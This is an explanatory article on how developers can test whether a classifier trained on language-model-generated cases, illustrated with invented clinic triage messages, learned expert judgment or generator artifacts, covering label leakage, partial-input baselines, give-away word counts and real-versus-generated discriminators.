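# Testing whether a model trained on generated cases learned expert judgment or artifacts of the generator

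## How a model can pass on generated cases without learning expert judgment

A text classifier learns from labelled examples. For tasks that require professional judgment, such as deciding which patient's message a clinic should answer first, real examples are hard to get because the messages are private and qualified labellers are few and expensive. Developers therefore often ask a large language model to write and label the examples. The language model, together with its prompts and filters, is the *generator*. Each text it writes is a *generated case* (or "synthetic case"), and the model that developers train on these cases is the *student*.

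A student model often scores well on generated cases held out from training. There are three possible explanations. The student may have learned the judgment the experts had in mind. It may have learned the generator's version of that judgment, including its mistakes. Or it may have learned wording patterns that accompany each label in generated text but that no expert would give as a reason. A clinic that uses the student needs to know which of these it learned, but can't determine that from the score alone.

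### From a policy to a student

In most pipelines, experts first supply a written policy, label definitions or a few examples, and developers turn these into prompts. The prompts may contain very little. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) compared four kinds of prompt in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*. The simplest gave basic task instructions and an average text length, the next added two human-written examples, and the other two added examples sorted by how hard a model had found them.

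The text and the label then come in one of two orders. In *label-first* generation, the prompt specifies the label ("write an urgent message") and the generator writes a text to match. In *label-after* generation, a model labels a text that already exists. Li, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models*, tried both orders while building a detector for signs of Alzheimer's disease in health records. Using a taxonomy based on expert knowledge, they had a language model label sentences from a public collection of records and, separately, write new sentences from each label's definition.

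Whether the label or the text comes first affects what can go wrong. If the generator's prompt includes the label, the wording of the case can reveal the answer, which is called label leakage. Labelling the case after it is written prevents this, but the label is then only as accurate as the model's reading of the case. When the texts are real, as in the health records, there are no oddities of generated prose, only labelling errors. *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators* (2023) makes the same distinction between a model that labels existing text and a model that writes text for a given label.

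Developers then filter the generated cases. Lago and colleagues dropped texts that overlapped too closely with one another or with their human-written reference data. Some teams also have a second language model grade each case and check its label. This catches careless errors, but if the second model makes the same mistakes as the generator, it will let those through. Finally, developers fine-tune the student model on most of the cases and score it on the rest. The student is often a small encoder such as DistilBERT or RoBERTa, which is better suited to classifying text than writing it.

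Lago and colleagues could score their student models on human-written test sets because these already existed for their tasks (sentiment, emotion, grammar). A new expert task usually has no such test set. In the simplest version of the pipeline, experts are therefore involved only at the start. Every label in the training and test sets is a *generator label*, the one the generator attached to the case. The data contain no *expert labels*, the judgments that qualified people would give on the same text.

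### Three rules, one score

In an invented example, a clinic wants a model that sorts patient messages into urgent and routine. Its triage nurses write a one-page policy under which a message is urgent if a clinician should deal with it the same day. A label-first generator writes 10,000 messages, half of them urgent. Developers train a student model on 8,000 and hold out 2,000. The student could learn any of three rules.

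The *nurses' rule* weighs the symptom, its course and the patient's history, as intended under the policy. It doesn't match about 4% of the held-out generator labels because the generator gave those messages labels that the nurses would not.

The *alarm-symptom rule* captures how the generator treats urgency. It labels a message urgent if the message names a frightening symptom, such as chest pain or bleeding, and routine otherwise. It also gets about 4% of messages wrong, mostly those in which the generator's text didn't match the label in its prompt.

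The *closing-line rule* classifies a message as urgent if its last sentence asks whether to come in, regardless of symptoms. This works on generated cases because nearly all the urgent messages end that way and nearly all the routine ones don't. The rule misclassifies the exceptions, about 4% of messages.

All three rules score about 96%. Now the nurses write 400 messages of their own, half of them urgent, in the manner of the patients they know, and agree on a label for each. A student that follows the nurses' rule, with a few slips, scores 95% on these. The alarm-symptom rule scores 79% and the closing-line rule 54%, little better than a coin. Four of the nurses' messages show where the rules part:

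| Message (invented) | Nurses' rule | Alarm-symptom rule | Closing-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New knee two weeks ago. That calf is swollen and warm since yesterday, probably slept on it wrong. Thanks!" | urgent | routine | routine |
| "Chest pain when I press on my ribs, same as last week when you did the ECG and it was fine. Can I get more of the gel?" | routine | urgent | routine |
| "cant get my breath, lips look blue" | urgent | urgent | routine |
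| "Bit of a sore throat since this morning, no fever. Should I come in?" | routine | routine | urgent |

The expert label matches the nurses' rule in all four. A swollen calf after surgery can mean a blood clot, even if the patient reports it cheerfully.

The alarm-symptom rule is a made-up example, but real language models can also judge urgency differently from physicians. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on triage decisions. The models mostly recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and their answers changed more when only the patient's tone or gender was altered. In one case of stomach pain, more hesitant wording led all five models to order a test or referral when they had ordered none before, while the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The study did not train student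 models on these answers, but a generator with such leanings would write them into its labels.

The closing line is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the reason an expert would give. It is also a *generator artifact* because it comes from the way the generator writes. Models also learn shortcuts from real data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples, mainly from image recognition, including a classifier that recognized cows by the grass around them and a pneumonia detector that learned to identify which hospital a scan came from and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

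Their toy experiment has the same structure as the patient messages case. The task was to tell stars from moons, and in training the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A network could solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. A simple fully connected network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved.

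### Why more generated messages do not help

The held-out score measures agreement with generator labels on texts that the generator itself wrote. Write $P_G$ for the distribution of those texts and $\mathrm{acc}_G$ for expected accuracy on them. For any two rules $f$ and $g$,

$$|\mathrm{acc}_G(f)-\mathrm{acc}_G(g)| \le P_G\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big).$$

Two rules can differ in score by no more than the share of generated cases on which they give different answers. If the generator seldom writes a calm message about a dangerous calf symptom, few cases of that kind will distinguish the nurses' rule from the alarm-symptom rule, and a bigger test set will not increase their share. A test of 200,000 messages would only confirm more precisely that both rules score 96%. With two labels, rules that each miss 4% can disagree on at most 8% of generated messages. On the nurses' messages, scores of 95%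 and 79% mean that the rules disagree on at least 16%.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) gives some reason to expect generated cases to be narrow in this way. It reports that generated texts are closer to one another, on average, than human texts are. These distances measure style rather than clinical content, so the result makes the worry plausible but doesn't prove it for any given dataset.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In systems for images, language and health records, they varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The predictors performed equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests,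 which are inputs that researchers design to expose what a model relies on. Which rule a student model learns may therefore depend on these arbitrary choices.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the data favour the wrong rule. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. Generated data can cause either problem. Suppose the generator mislabelled 10% of its messages by the nurses' standard, always in the same way. A student that followed the nurses' rule perfectly would score 90% on the held-out set, while one that copied the mistakes could score close to 100%. A developer who kept the best-scoring model would then discard the one that had learned the nurses' rule.

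Mixing some true labels into the training data does not guarantee that a model will learn the truth. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analysed a learner that retrains in rounds. Each new example gets its label from the previous round's model with probability $\alpha$ and from the truth otherwise. They proved that once $\alpha$ exceeds one half, the standard method of picking the rule with the fewest errors on the pooled data can stop improving before it reaches the truth, even when the task is only to find a cut-off point on a line. They also constructed algorithms that reach the truth at any level of contamination, if the amount of computation is ignored. Their learner starts from true labels, and its false labels come from its own earlier versions. A student that sees only an outside generator's labels has less information about the truth.

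### What published scores measure

In August 2026, Apartsin and Aperstein surveyed the use of models trained on generated text for medical communication, such as patient messages, ambulance reports and nurses' handovers (*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*). They found that most studies test only on held-out generated text, and that there is still little evidence from authentic text.

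The survey by Apartsin and Aperstein includes thirteen of their own case studies, only one of which reports its score on real text. In that study, two reviewers labelled 5,000 medication questions from real forums, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra training examples of the rare critical class. The best student models reached 0.92 accuracy on real questions. Real questions were also in the training data, so even this result does not show what a student model learns from generated cases alone. The thirteen studies grew out of course projects at one institute, and Apartsin and Aperstein chose them to span different channels of communication. They are good examples of the habit of not reporting scores on real text, but they provide little evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

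A DistilBERT model fine-tuned on emergency department arrival complaints generated by GPT-4 sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 0.964 accuracy, almost exactly the figure in the invented example, but its recall was 0.594. If that is recall on urgent complaints, as the survey's discussion of safety implies, the model missed about four in ten urgent cases, even on text from the same generator. A plain logistic regression on word frequencies had lower accuracy, 0.810, but higher recall, 0.873.

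The study of messages from women after a caesarean section is more telling. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 of them, with the severity fixed in the prompt. Without training on the task, the same model then sorted held-out messages into four severity levels with 0.980 accuracy, slightly above the best fine-tuned student at 0.975. Accuracy this high is roughly what one would expect when a model classifies messages it generated, and it could be just as high if midwives disputed many of the labels. Apartsin and Aperstein themselves say that whether the messages match their intended labels still needs validation.

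In a third study, on distress in messages from cancer patients, the generated texts never included the name of their label. A word-frequency model still slightly outperformed DistilBERT at distinguishing seven kinds of emotional response (0.856 against 0.834 on macro-F1, which weights every class equally). The labels could evidently be predicted mostly from individual words. Those words may be ones that people use to express distress, or ones that the generator tends to use for each label.

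### When the experts differ

So far the nurses in the example have agreed with one another. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution to a task depends on who is judging. Nobody disputes which shapes are stars and which are moons, but clinicians do disagree about urgency. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, note that the meaning of "urgent" varies with a clinician's specialty, experience and location. They asked which of two messages was more urgent instead of asking for a category. Two annotators agreed on 17 of 20 pairs, though 20 pairs is too small a sample to rely on heavily.

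Experts are less likely to agree exactly when they rate on a finer scale. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated triage advice on a six-point scale and gave the same score in 37.5% of cases, though they were within one point of each other in 87.5%. Agreement also depends on the text. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, agreement among physicians was 96% on exam-style dermatology cases and 86% on posts written by patients. Of the three decisions, the physicians agreed least on whether a patient could manage at home.

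"Intended judgment" therefore needs a definition before anyone can test for it. One clinician's answer is a poor standard. *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use* compared nurses' triage categories with those of an expert panel at a district hospital in Botswana and found that 64% matched. A majority vote of several experts is better, and an answer that a panel settles on after discussing its disagreements is better still. Cases that still divide the panel after discussion are *ambiguous cases*, and a student that takes one side on them has not made a mistake. A *borderline case* lies close to the line between two answers, but experts still mostly agree on it, so a student can get it wrong.

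Disagreement also limits how small a difference the test can detect. If a second panel of nurses reversed 5% of the labels on the 400 messages, each rule's score could move by at most five points. The 16-point gap between the nurses' rule and the alarm-symptom rule would shrink to six points at worst, but a three-point gap could vanish or change sign.

Experts can also agree on a label for different reasons. One nurse may mark the swollen calf urgent because she fears a clot, and another because she fears an infection. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the reasons experts would give, so the panel has to record its reasons along with its labels.

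## Label cues in generated cases and tests that hide part of the case

In label-first generation, the prompt includes the label the case is supposed to have. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) prints a typical prompt, from a project on detecting whether a chatbot's reply follows the user's instruction. The prompt contains a one-paragraph definition of one class, one hand-written example, and an instruction to write a batch of new and varied examples of that class. The label can then leak into the generated text in several ways.

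The most obvious cue is the label's own name. A generator told to write an urgent message may have the patient ask for "an urgent appointment". Developers can forbid the word, but other words may still predict the label. For example, the messages from cancer patients never named their label, but a word-frequency model still classified them well.

Length can also reveal the label, for example if urgent messages run to six sentences and routine ones to two. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The share of answers containing a number differed much less (71.1% against 66.9%).

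The order of information in a case can also reveal its label. For example, the generator might open urgent messages with the symptom and routine ones with a greeting. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) cites evidence that language models writing multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in certain positions, which depend on the model family.

Developers can weaken the link between a case's label and its style by choosing the two separately. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) did this for 10,000 generated course reviews, so the same labels recur across different courses and styles. This method separates the label only from attributes that the developers thought to list. If the prompt still names the label, the label can influence any attribute they left out.

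### Hiding part of the message

A *partial-input baseline* is a model trained on only part of each case, a part that should not suffice to decide the label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training case and every test case down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut training cases.
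4. Score it on the cut test cases.

For the clinic's patient messages, developers might train a model on only the last sentence of each of the 8,000 training messages and score it on the last sentences of the other 2,000. The closing-line rule gets 96% of the held-out messages right, so this model would also score about 96%, even though its input would omit most of the symptoms. No nurse could triage a patient from "Should I come in?", so the generated text must reveal the label through something other than clinical information.

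Developers could detect the alarm-symptom rule with a baseline that receives only the names of the symptoms, with everything about their course and the patient's history deleted. This baseline would also score about 96%. Symptoms are a relevant cue because nurses use them too, but the nurses' policy also gives weight to course and history. A score this high means that the generator wrote very few messages in which course or history changes the answer.

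Both readings depend on how much the fragment should reveal about the label. The nurses can estimate this by labelling a sample of fragments themselves. If they match the generator's label on 60% of last sentences and the baseline matches it on 96%, the difference needs explaining.

A baseline that sees only the last sentence of each case may score well for legitimate reasons. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. The models succeeded partly by using shallow cues and partly by inferring the missing question and then solving it, which takes real skill. A closing line such as "Should I come in about the chest pain?" would also give the baseline a legitimate clue. Someone therefore has to read the cases it gets right to see whether they contain such clues.

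### Counting give-away words

A simpler test looks for single words that predict a label. For each word $w$ and label $l$, developers count the training cases that contain the word and find what share of them carry the label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w,l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

The counts below are invented for the 8,000 training messages, half of them urgent.

| Word | Urgent messages with the word | Routine messages with the word | p(urgent given the word) |
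|---|---|---|---|
| come | 3,840 | 160 | 0.96 |
| worried | 900 | 300 | 0.75 |
| refill | 14 | 686 | 0.02 |
| bleeding | 460 | 40 | 0.92 |
| fainted | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.8, "come", "bleeding" and "fainted" are give-away words for urgent, and "refill", at 0.98, is one for routine. "Fainted" has the highest value but occurs in only six messages, so it can barely affect a student's score. Sorting by frequency correctly puts "come" first.

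The threshold has to suit the mix of labels. Here an uninformative word would have a value of 0.5, but if only one message in ten were urgent, it would have a value of 0.1. A word at 0.4 would then be a strong cue, and a threshold of 0.8 would miss it.

The count can't show whether a word is a shortcut. A nurse would dismiss "come" at once but might well mention a refill request when explaining why a message can wait. "Bleeding" is harder to judge because it is often a good reason for urgency, but 0.92 may be too high if the nurses would treat a nosebleed that has stopped as routine. A few hundred real messages, if the clinic has them, would give a value to compare with 0.92.

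### Inference data rebuilt with language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, applied both tests to generated data and to a human-written dataset made from the same instructions. Their task was natural language inference. Each case has two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and the label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A model given only the hypothesis should do little better than chance (one in three).

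The human-written data came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers knew the label before they wrote each sentence, and researchers already knew that this had left cues in the data. Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the training captions, which made 133,629 training pairs per model.

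They then checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped PaLM 2, where agreement was 77.0%. The generated hypotheses shared few words with their SNLI counterparts, so the models had not simply copied the corpus from memory.

BERT, a small text encoder, reached 72% accuracy on SNLI when fine-tuned on the hypotheses alone. On the generated sets, it reached 86% for Mistral, 91% for Llama and 96% for GPT-4. GPT-4's data had the strongest cues but also the most accurate labels, so a team that relied on manual label checks for quality control, as many do, would have ranked it best.

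Words that give away the label explain much of this. In the GPT-4 training set, "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, and examples containing it have a 0.92 probability of being contradictions, because GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting the people in a pool. In the Mistral set, "There" occurs 16,707 times, with a 0.99 probability of entailment. The most frequent give-away word in SNLI, which people wrote, is "sleeping", and it occurs 1,747 times. People and language models used similar tricks, such as negation for contradictions and added detail for neutral sentences, but the models repeated theirs far more often.

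Some of the words that signal a label came from the prompt. Proebsting and Poliak noted in an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), that "Someone" and "catch", which signal neutral in Llama's data, both appear in the prompt's examples. If a clinic puts the same urgent example into every prompt for urgent messages, words from that example could also become cues for the urgent label.

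They tested how few words a classifier needs by picking the most informative ones with a chi-squared test and training a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate word counts, on those alone. With ten words, its accuracy exceeded 60% on each generated dataset, but on SNLI it was barely higher than always guessing the most common label would give.

Finally, they tested each hypothesis-only classifier on every dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the BERT classifiers.

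| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on GPT-4 | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on people (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| People (SNLI) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses scored between 0.68 and 0.81 on another's, but only 0.51 to 0.65 on human-written ones. The generators evidently share some cues, so a student could rely on one of them and still do well on cases from a second generator. The classifier trained on human hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (0.88) than on human ones (0.72), which suggests that the crowd workers' cues appear more consistently in GPT-4's hypotheses than in the workers' own.

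The experiment used unfiltered output from a single prompt. A careful pipeline would remove some of the repetition, and repetition on the scale of ten thousand swimming pools would be easy to spot.

### Newer generated data

The models in that experiment date from 2023. More recent measurements cover other tasks, and their results vary widely.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited benchmarks that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Their classifier had no access to the question and used only six surface features of the answer, including its length, negations and hedging words. They reported its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark from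 2025, it was 0.821, and length alone gave 0.710. MedHallu's correct answers are conclusions from a set of biomedical research questions, while a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the features may reflect who wrote an answer rather than anything that makes it wrong.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a model on answer options without the questions. The model scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a benchmark built with help from language models, where random guessing would score 10%.

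Xin found much weaker label cues in GooseReason-0.7M, a 2026 collection of reasoning questions. Its makers hid a span of real text and had a language model write wrong alternatives. Five surface statistics separated real spans from generated ones with an AUC of only 0.562. For programming questions the AUC was 0.416, slightly worse than guessing. In the ten programming questions Xin read, every wrong answer was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">", which leaves almost no room for a difference in style.

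None of these studies repeats Proebsting and Poliak's experiment with a newer model, so they can't show whether better generators leave weaker cues, but they show that how developers construct the cases matters a great deal.

### Label names in generated patents

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, audited for leakage in more detail as part of a study of when generated text that resembles real patents less closely is still useful. The task was to assign assistive-technology patents to 64 categories, such as cochlear implants. In the scarcest setting, they added more than 20,000 texts from small open language models to 165 real training patents. Each prompt named the target categories and included three real patents from them. The added texts raised the micro-F1 of BERT-for-Patents, an encoder pretrained on patents, from 0.120 to 0.702. Micro-F1 combines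 precision and recall over all the labels.

The test set consisted of real patents, so a cue found only in generated text could not have raised the score. The audit therefore measures only how much of the improvement depends on category names, which real patents also use.

Half of the real training patents mentioned at least one category name, compared with 79% to 91% of the generated texts, depending on the generator. The average category name appeared in 1.05% of real documents and 2.0% to 2.7% of generated ones. The classifier did not improve most on the categories whose names the generators overused most.

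Yousefiramandi and Cooney then replaced every category name with a placeholder, in both training and test texts, and retrained. The score fell from 0.702 to 0.654. Masking also lowered the score of the model trained on real patents alone, from 0.120 to 0.109, so about 94% of the improvement over that model remained.

In a further test, they removed the category names from the prompts, kept the bodies of the three example patents, and generated new texts. The score fell from 0.693 to 0.593. Measured from the starting point of 0.120, the gain fell from 0.573 to 0.473, so about 83% of it remained. They report that 86% of the gain remained, but that figure is the ratio of the two scores.

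That starting point is also easy to beat. Repeating the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the augmented one gave 0.678. The best generated data added 0.024 to that, and the data generated without category names did worse than the repeated patents. Removing the names may have lowered the score by removing label leakage, but it may also have produced texts that fit their labels less well, because the generator was told only to write about "an unspecified assistive-technology domain".

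The second classifier, ModernBERT, depended more on the names in the prompt. Its score dropped from 0.622 to 0.029 without them, mostly because of a numerical fault in training. After Yousefiramandi and Cooney fixed the fault, the score recovered to 0.417, which kept only about a third of the original gain over the model trained on real patents alone (0.314). They think a shift in the training text probably caused the remaining loss, but their audit doesn't separate that effect from leakage.

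They acknowledge that the audit did not test paraphrases. It masked only the official category names and their common plurals, and the example patents still gave the generator each category's vocabulary. Real documents have the same problem. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an Indian court case in which the accused "dishonestly and fraudulently" altered a minutes book. One of the statutes a model has to predict for this case punishes whoever "fraudulently or dishonestly" uses a forged document. Masking the statute's number would leave those words in place, and it isn't obvious that they should be removed, since a lawyer would rely on them too.

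### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

Developers who find a cue can remove it and run the baseline again, but removing even the strongest cues may change the score little. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which the subject field alone predicted every label. With that field, duplicates and the tags naming the news source all removed, a simple classifier's F1 score was only 0.012 lower. The remaining cues were small differences in style spread throughout the text.

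Namjoo and colleagues removed whole pairs of answers instead, starting with those that most strengthened their six cues. In TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, this left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. The 0.528 is based on the same six cues that guided the removal, so it doesn't measure any others.

Feng and colleagues showed that a baseline given only one sentence can miss a cue that reveals every label. They altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Each pair of code words stood for one label, but any single code word occurred equally often with all three. A model that saw both sentences could therefore read every label from the code words, but they didn't help a model that saw only one.

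The patient messages could contain the same kind of pattern. Suppose half of the urgent messages open with "Hi" but don't end with "Thanks", and the other half do the reverse. Half of the routine messages have both words and half have neither. A message with either word then has a 0.5 probability of being urgent, so a baseline that sees only the first or only the last sentence can't use the words to predict the label. A student that reads the whole message could get every label right from the greeting and the sign-off.

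Feng and colleagues also found an example in unaltered SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise to its input raised the score to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the cases it had previously missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but people near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

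When models that see only the hypothesis fail, strong cues in the hypothesis alone are less likely, but the result can't rule out cues that need both sentences. Researchers still take such a failure to mean that a dataset is free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores between 21% and 29% for hypothesis-only models, compares them with a chance level of 33.3%, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

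The result also depends on whether the baseline was trained to use the cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compared HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, with GoldenSwag, a cleaned version. GoldenSwag seemed cleaner when a language model was only prompted with the options. After training on the options alone, a model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Someone who skipped the third step of the procedure would have picked the wrong dataset as the cleaner one.

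Developers can check that their test is able to detect label cues. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes training data for sorting legal communications, with labels that include urgency. A classifier that sees only surface features, such as length or the presence of a phrase, must not predict any label better than it would if the labels were shuffled at random. The developers also plant known cues to confirm that the classifier detects them. If it does, its failure to predict labels in the data without planted cues is stronger evidence that the data lacks such cues, but only ones similar to those planted.

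### Cues that a student does not learn

A successful baseline shows that a cue is available, but a student trained on whole cases may not use it. The direct test is to edit the cue in a test message and see whether the student's answer changes. Researchers have also compared students trained on data containing different amounts of a cue.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected generated data to strengthen a well-known shortcut in natural language inference. Models tend to answer "entailment" when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The shortcut usually works but fails on pairs such as "The nurse called the patient" and "The patient called the nurse". The HANS test set consists of cases built to expose this shortcut and two related ones.

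They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as the generator on MultiNLI, a human-written inference dataset. The generator's prompt stated the label before the sentences. They first trained the student, another copy of Llama-2-7B, on anywhere from none to all of the roughly 392,000 human-written training examples. They then trained it further on up to 73,080 generated examples or, for comparison, the same number of human-written ones.

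Full word overlap occurred in 3.9% of the generated entailment cases and 1.6% of the human-written ones. But it was also more common in the other two classes of the generated data, so it predicted the label only slightly better than in the human-written data. By the formula for give-away words, the probability of entailment given full overlap was about 0.90 in the human-written data and 0.92 in the generated data.

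Zhang and Pavlick predicted that scores would rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. This pattern was clear only for the student that started with 20,000 human examples. The HANS score of the student that started with all the human examples also fell, but not steadily as generated data was added. In most settings, human-written data helped more on HANS, or harmed less, than generated data.

They also built a deliberately biased set, in which every entailment case had full overlap and no other case did. Students trained on it fell towards zero accuracy on the HANS cases where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. A student can therefore learn the shortcut from generated data if the cue is strong enough, and HANS can detect it. A rise from 0.90 to 0.92 was too small to have a consistent effect, but this is little reassurance about cues such as Mistral's "There", at 0.99, or the clinic's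 closing question. Most of these students were also first trained on thousands of human examples, unlike a student trained only on generated messages.

Xin reports a similar result for GooseReason, whose questions take their correct answers from real text and their wrong answers from a language model. Xin trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and another on versions in which all the answers, correct and wrong, had been rewritten by the same process. Xin then put one unrewritten wrong answer back among the rewritten options of each test question. Accuracy fell by 0.021 for the first model and 0.027 for the second, so training on the original questions had not made the model more dependent on the cue.

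This is weak evidence that the cue is harmless. Each model trained once, for only 60 steps, and the one trained on the original questions scored 28.3% on questions of the same kind, where guessing gives 25%. It had barely started to learn the task, and longer training could still teach it the cue.

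## Classifiers that tell real cases from generated ones

Partial-input baselines and word counts need only the generated data. If the clinic also has real patient messages, developers can check how the generated ones differ from them without labeling the real messages first. The usual method is to train a second classifier, called a *discriminator*, to tell whether a message is real or generated. Anything in the text that helps the discriminator tell them apart is a *provenance signal*.

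### The two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of real and generated cases and mark each with its source.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train the discriminator on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

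If the real and generated cases come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy except by luck. With $n$ test cases, the accuracy of random guessing has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Suppose the clinic gets permission to use 1,000 archived messages, and developers add 1,000 generated ones and keep 400 of the 2,000 for testing. The standard deviation is then 0.025, so guessing would give an accuracy above 54% only about one time in twenty.

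The accuracy also shows how far apart the two distributions are. Their *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of texts. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, give the lowest error that any discriminator can reach when the classes are equal in size. In terms of accuracy, the best possible result is

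$$\mathrm{acc}^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

An actual discriminator may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, $2\,\mathrm{acc}-1$. If the clinic's discriminator recognizes 82% of the real test messages and 98% of the generated ones, for an overall accuracy of 90%, TV is at least 0.80. A correction for the size of the test set, from *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020), lowers the bound to about 0.75.

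A small total variation distance (TV) between real and generated messages would reassure the clinic, because a student's rate of disagreement with the nurses can differ between the two by at most TV. But a discriminator can only show that TV is large, since a better discriminator might succeed where one has failed.

### Finding out what the discriminator uses

Developers can start by reading the messages that the discriminator classifies most confidently. If the discriminator works from word frequencies, they can also list the words with the largest weights.

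Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, applied more systematic methods to generated census records. They shuffled the values of a single feature across all records and measured how much worse the discriminator became. Varying one feature while holding the rest fixed showed that the generator had produced fractional values for an education code that takes only whole numbers in the real data. They also searched for the smallest changes that would make a generated record pass as real. One record described a 17-year-old whose education had stopped at seventh or eighth grade, while real people with that level of education were 49 on average. Raising the education code alone was almost enough to make the record look real.

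For patient messages, developers could correct the spelling in every message, or delete the last sentence of each one, then retrain the discriminator and see how far its accuracy falls.

A classifier may tell real cases from generated ones by a trivial difference. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports that detectors overfit to punctuation marks and whitespace. It is worth standardizing line breaks and quotation marks across both sets of messages before training the classifier.

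### When a provenance signal predicts the label

A feature that distinguishes generated messages from real ones is a shortcut for the label only if it also predicts the label among the generated messages. Because the student trains only on generated messages, a feature they all share can't help it predict the label, however unusual that feature is in real patients' messages.

The clinic's messages can illustrate this. According to its records, about one real message in ten is urgent, so the developers draw 100 urgent and 900 routine messages from the generated set. If they had drawn equal numbers, the discriminator could have used urgency itself as a sign that a message was generated. They then find two differences (the figures are invented):

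| Feature | Real messages | Generated sample | Generated, urgent | Generated, routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typing mistakes | 18% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Last sentence asks whether to come in | 3% | 13% | 96% | 4% |

The absence of typing mistakes alone separates real from generated messages with 90% accuracy, but it is equally common in urgent and routine generated messages, so it doesn't help a student predict the label. The closing question alone gives only 55% accuracy, since most generated messages are routine and lack it, but it is the feature a student can use to predict the label.

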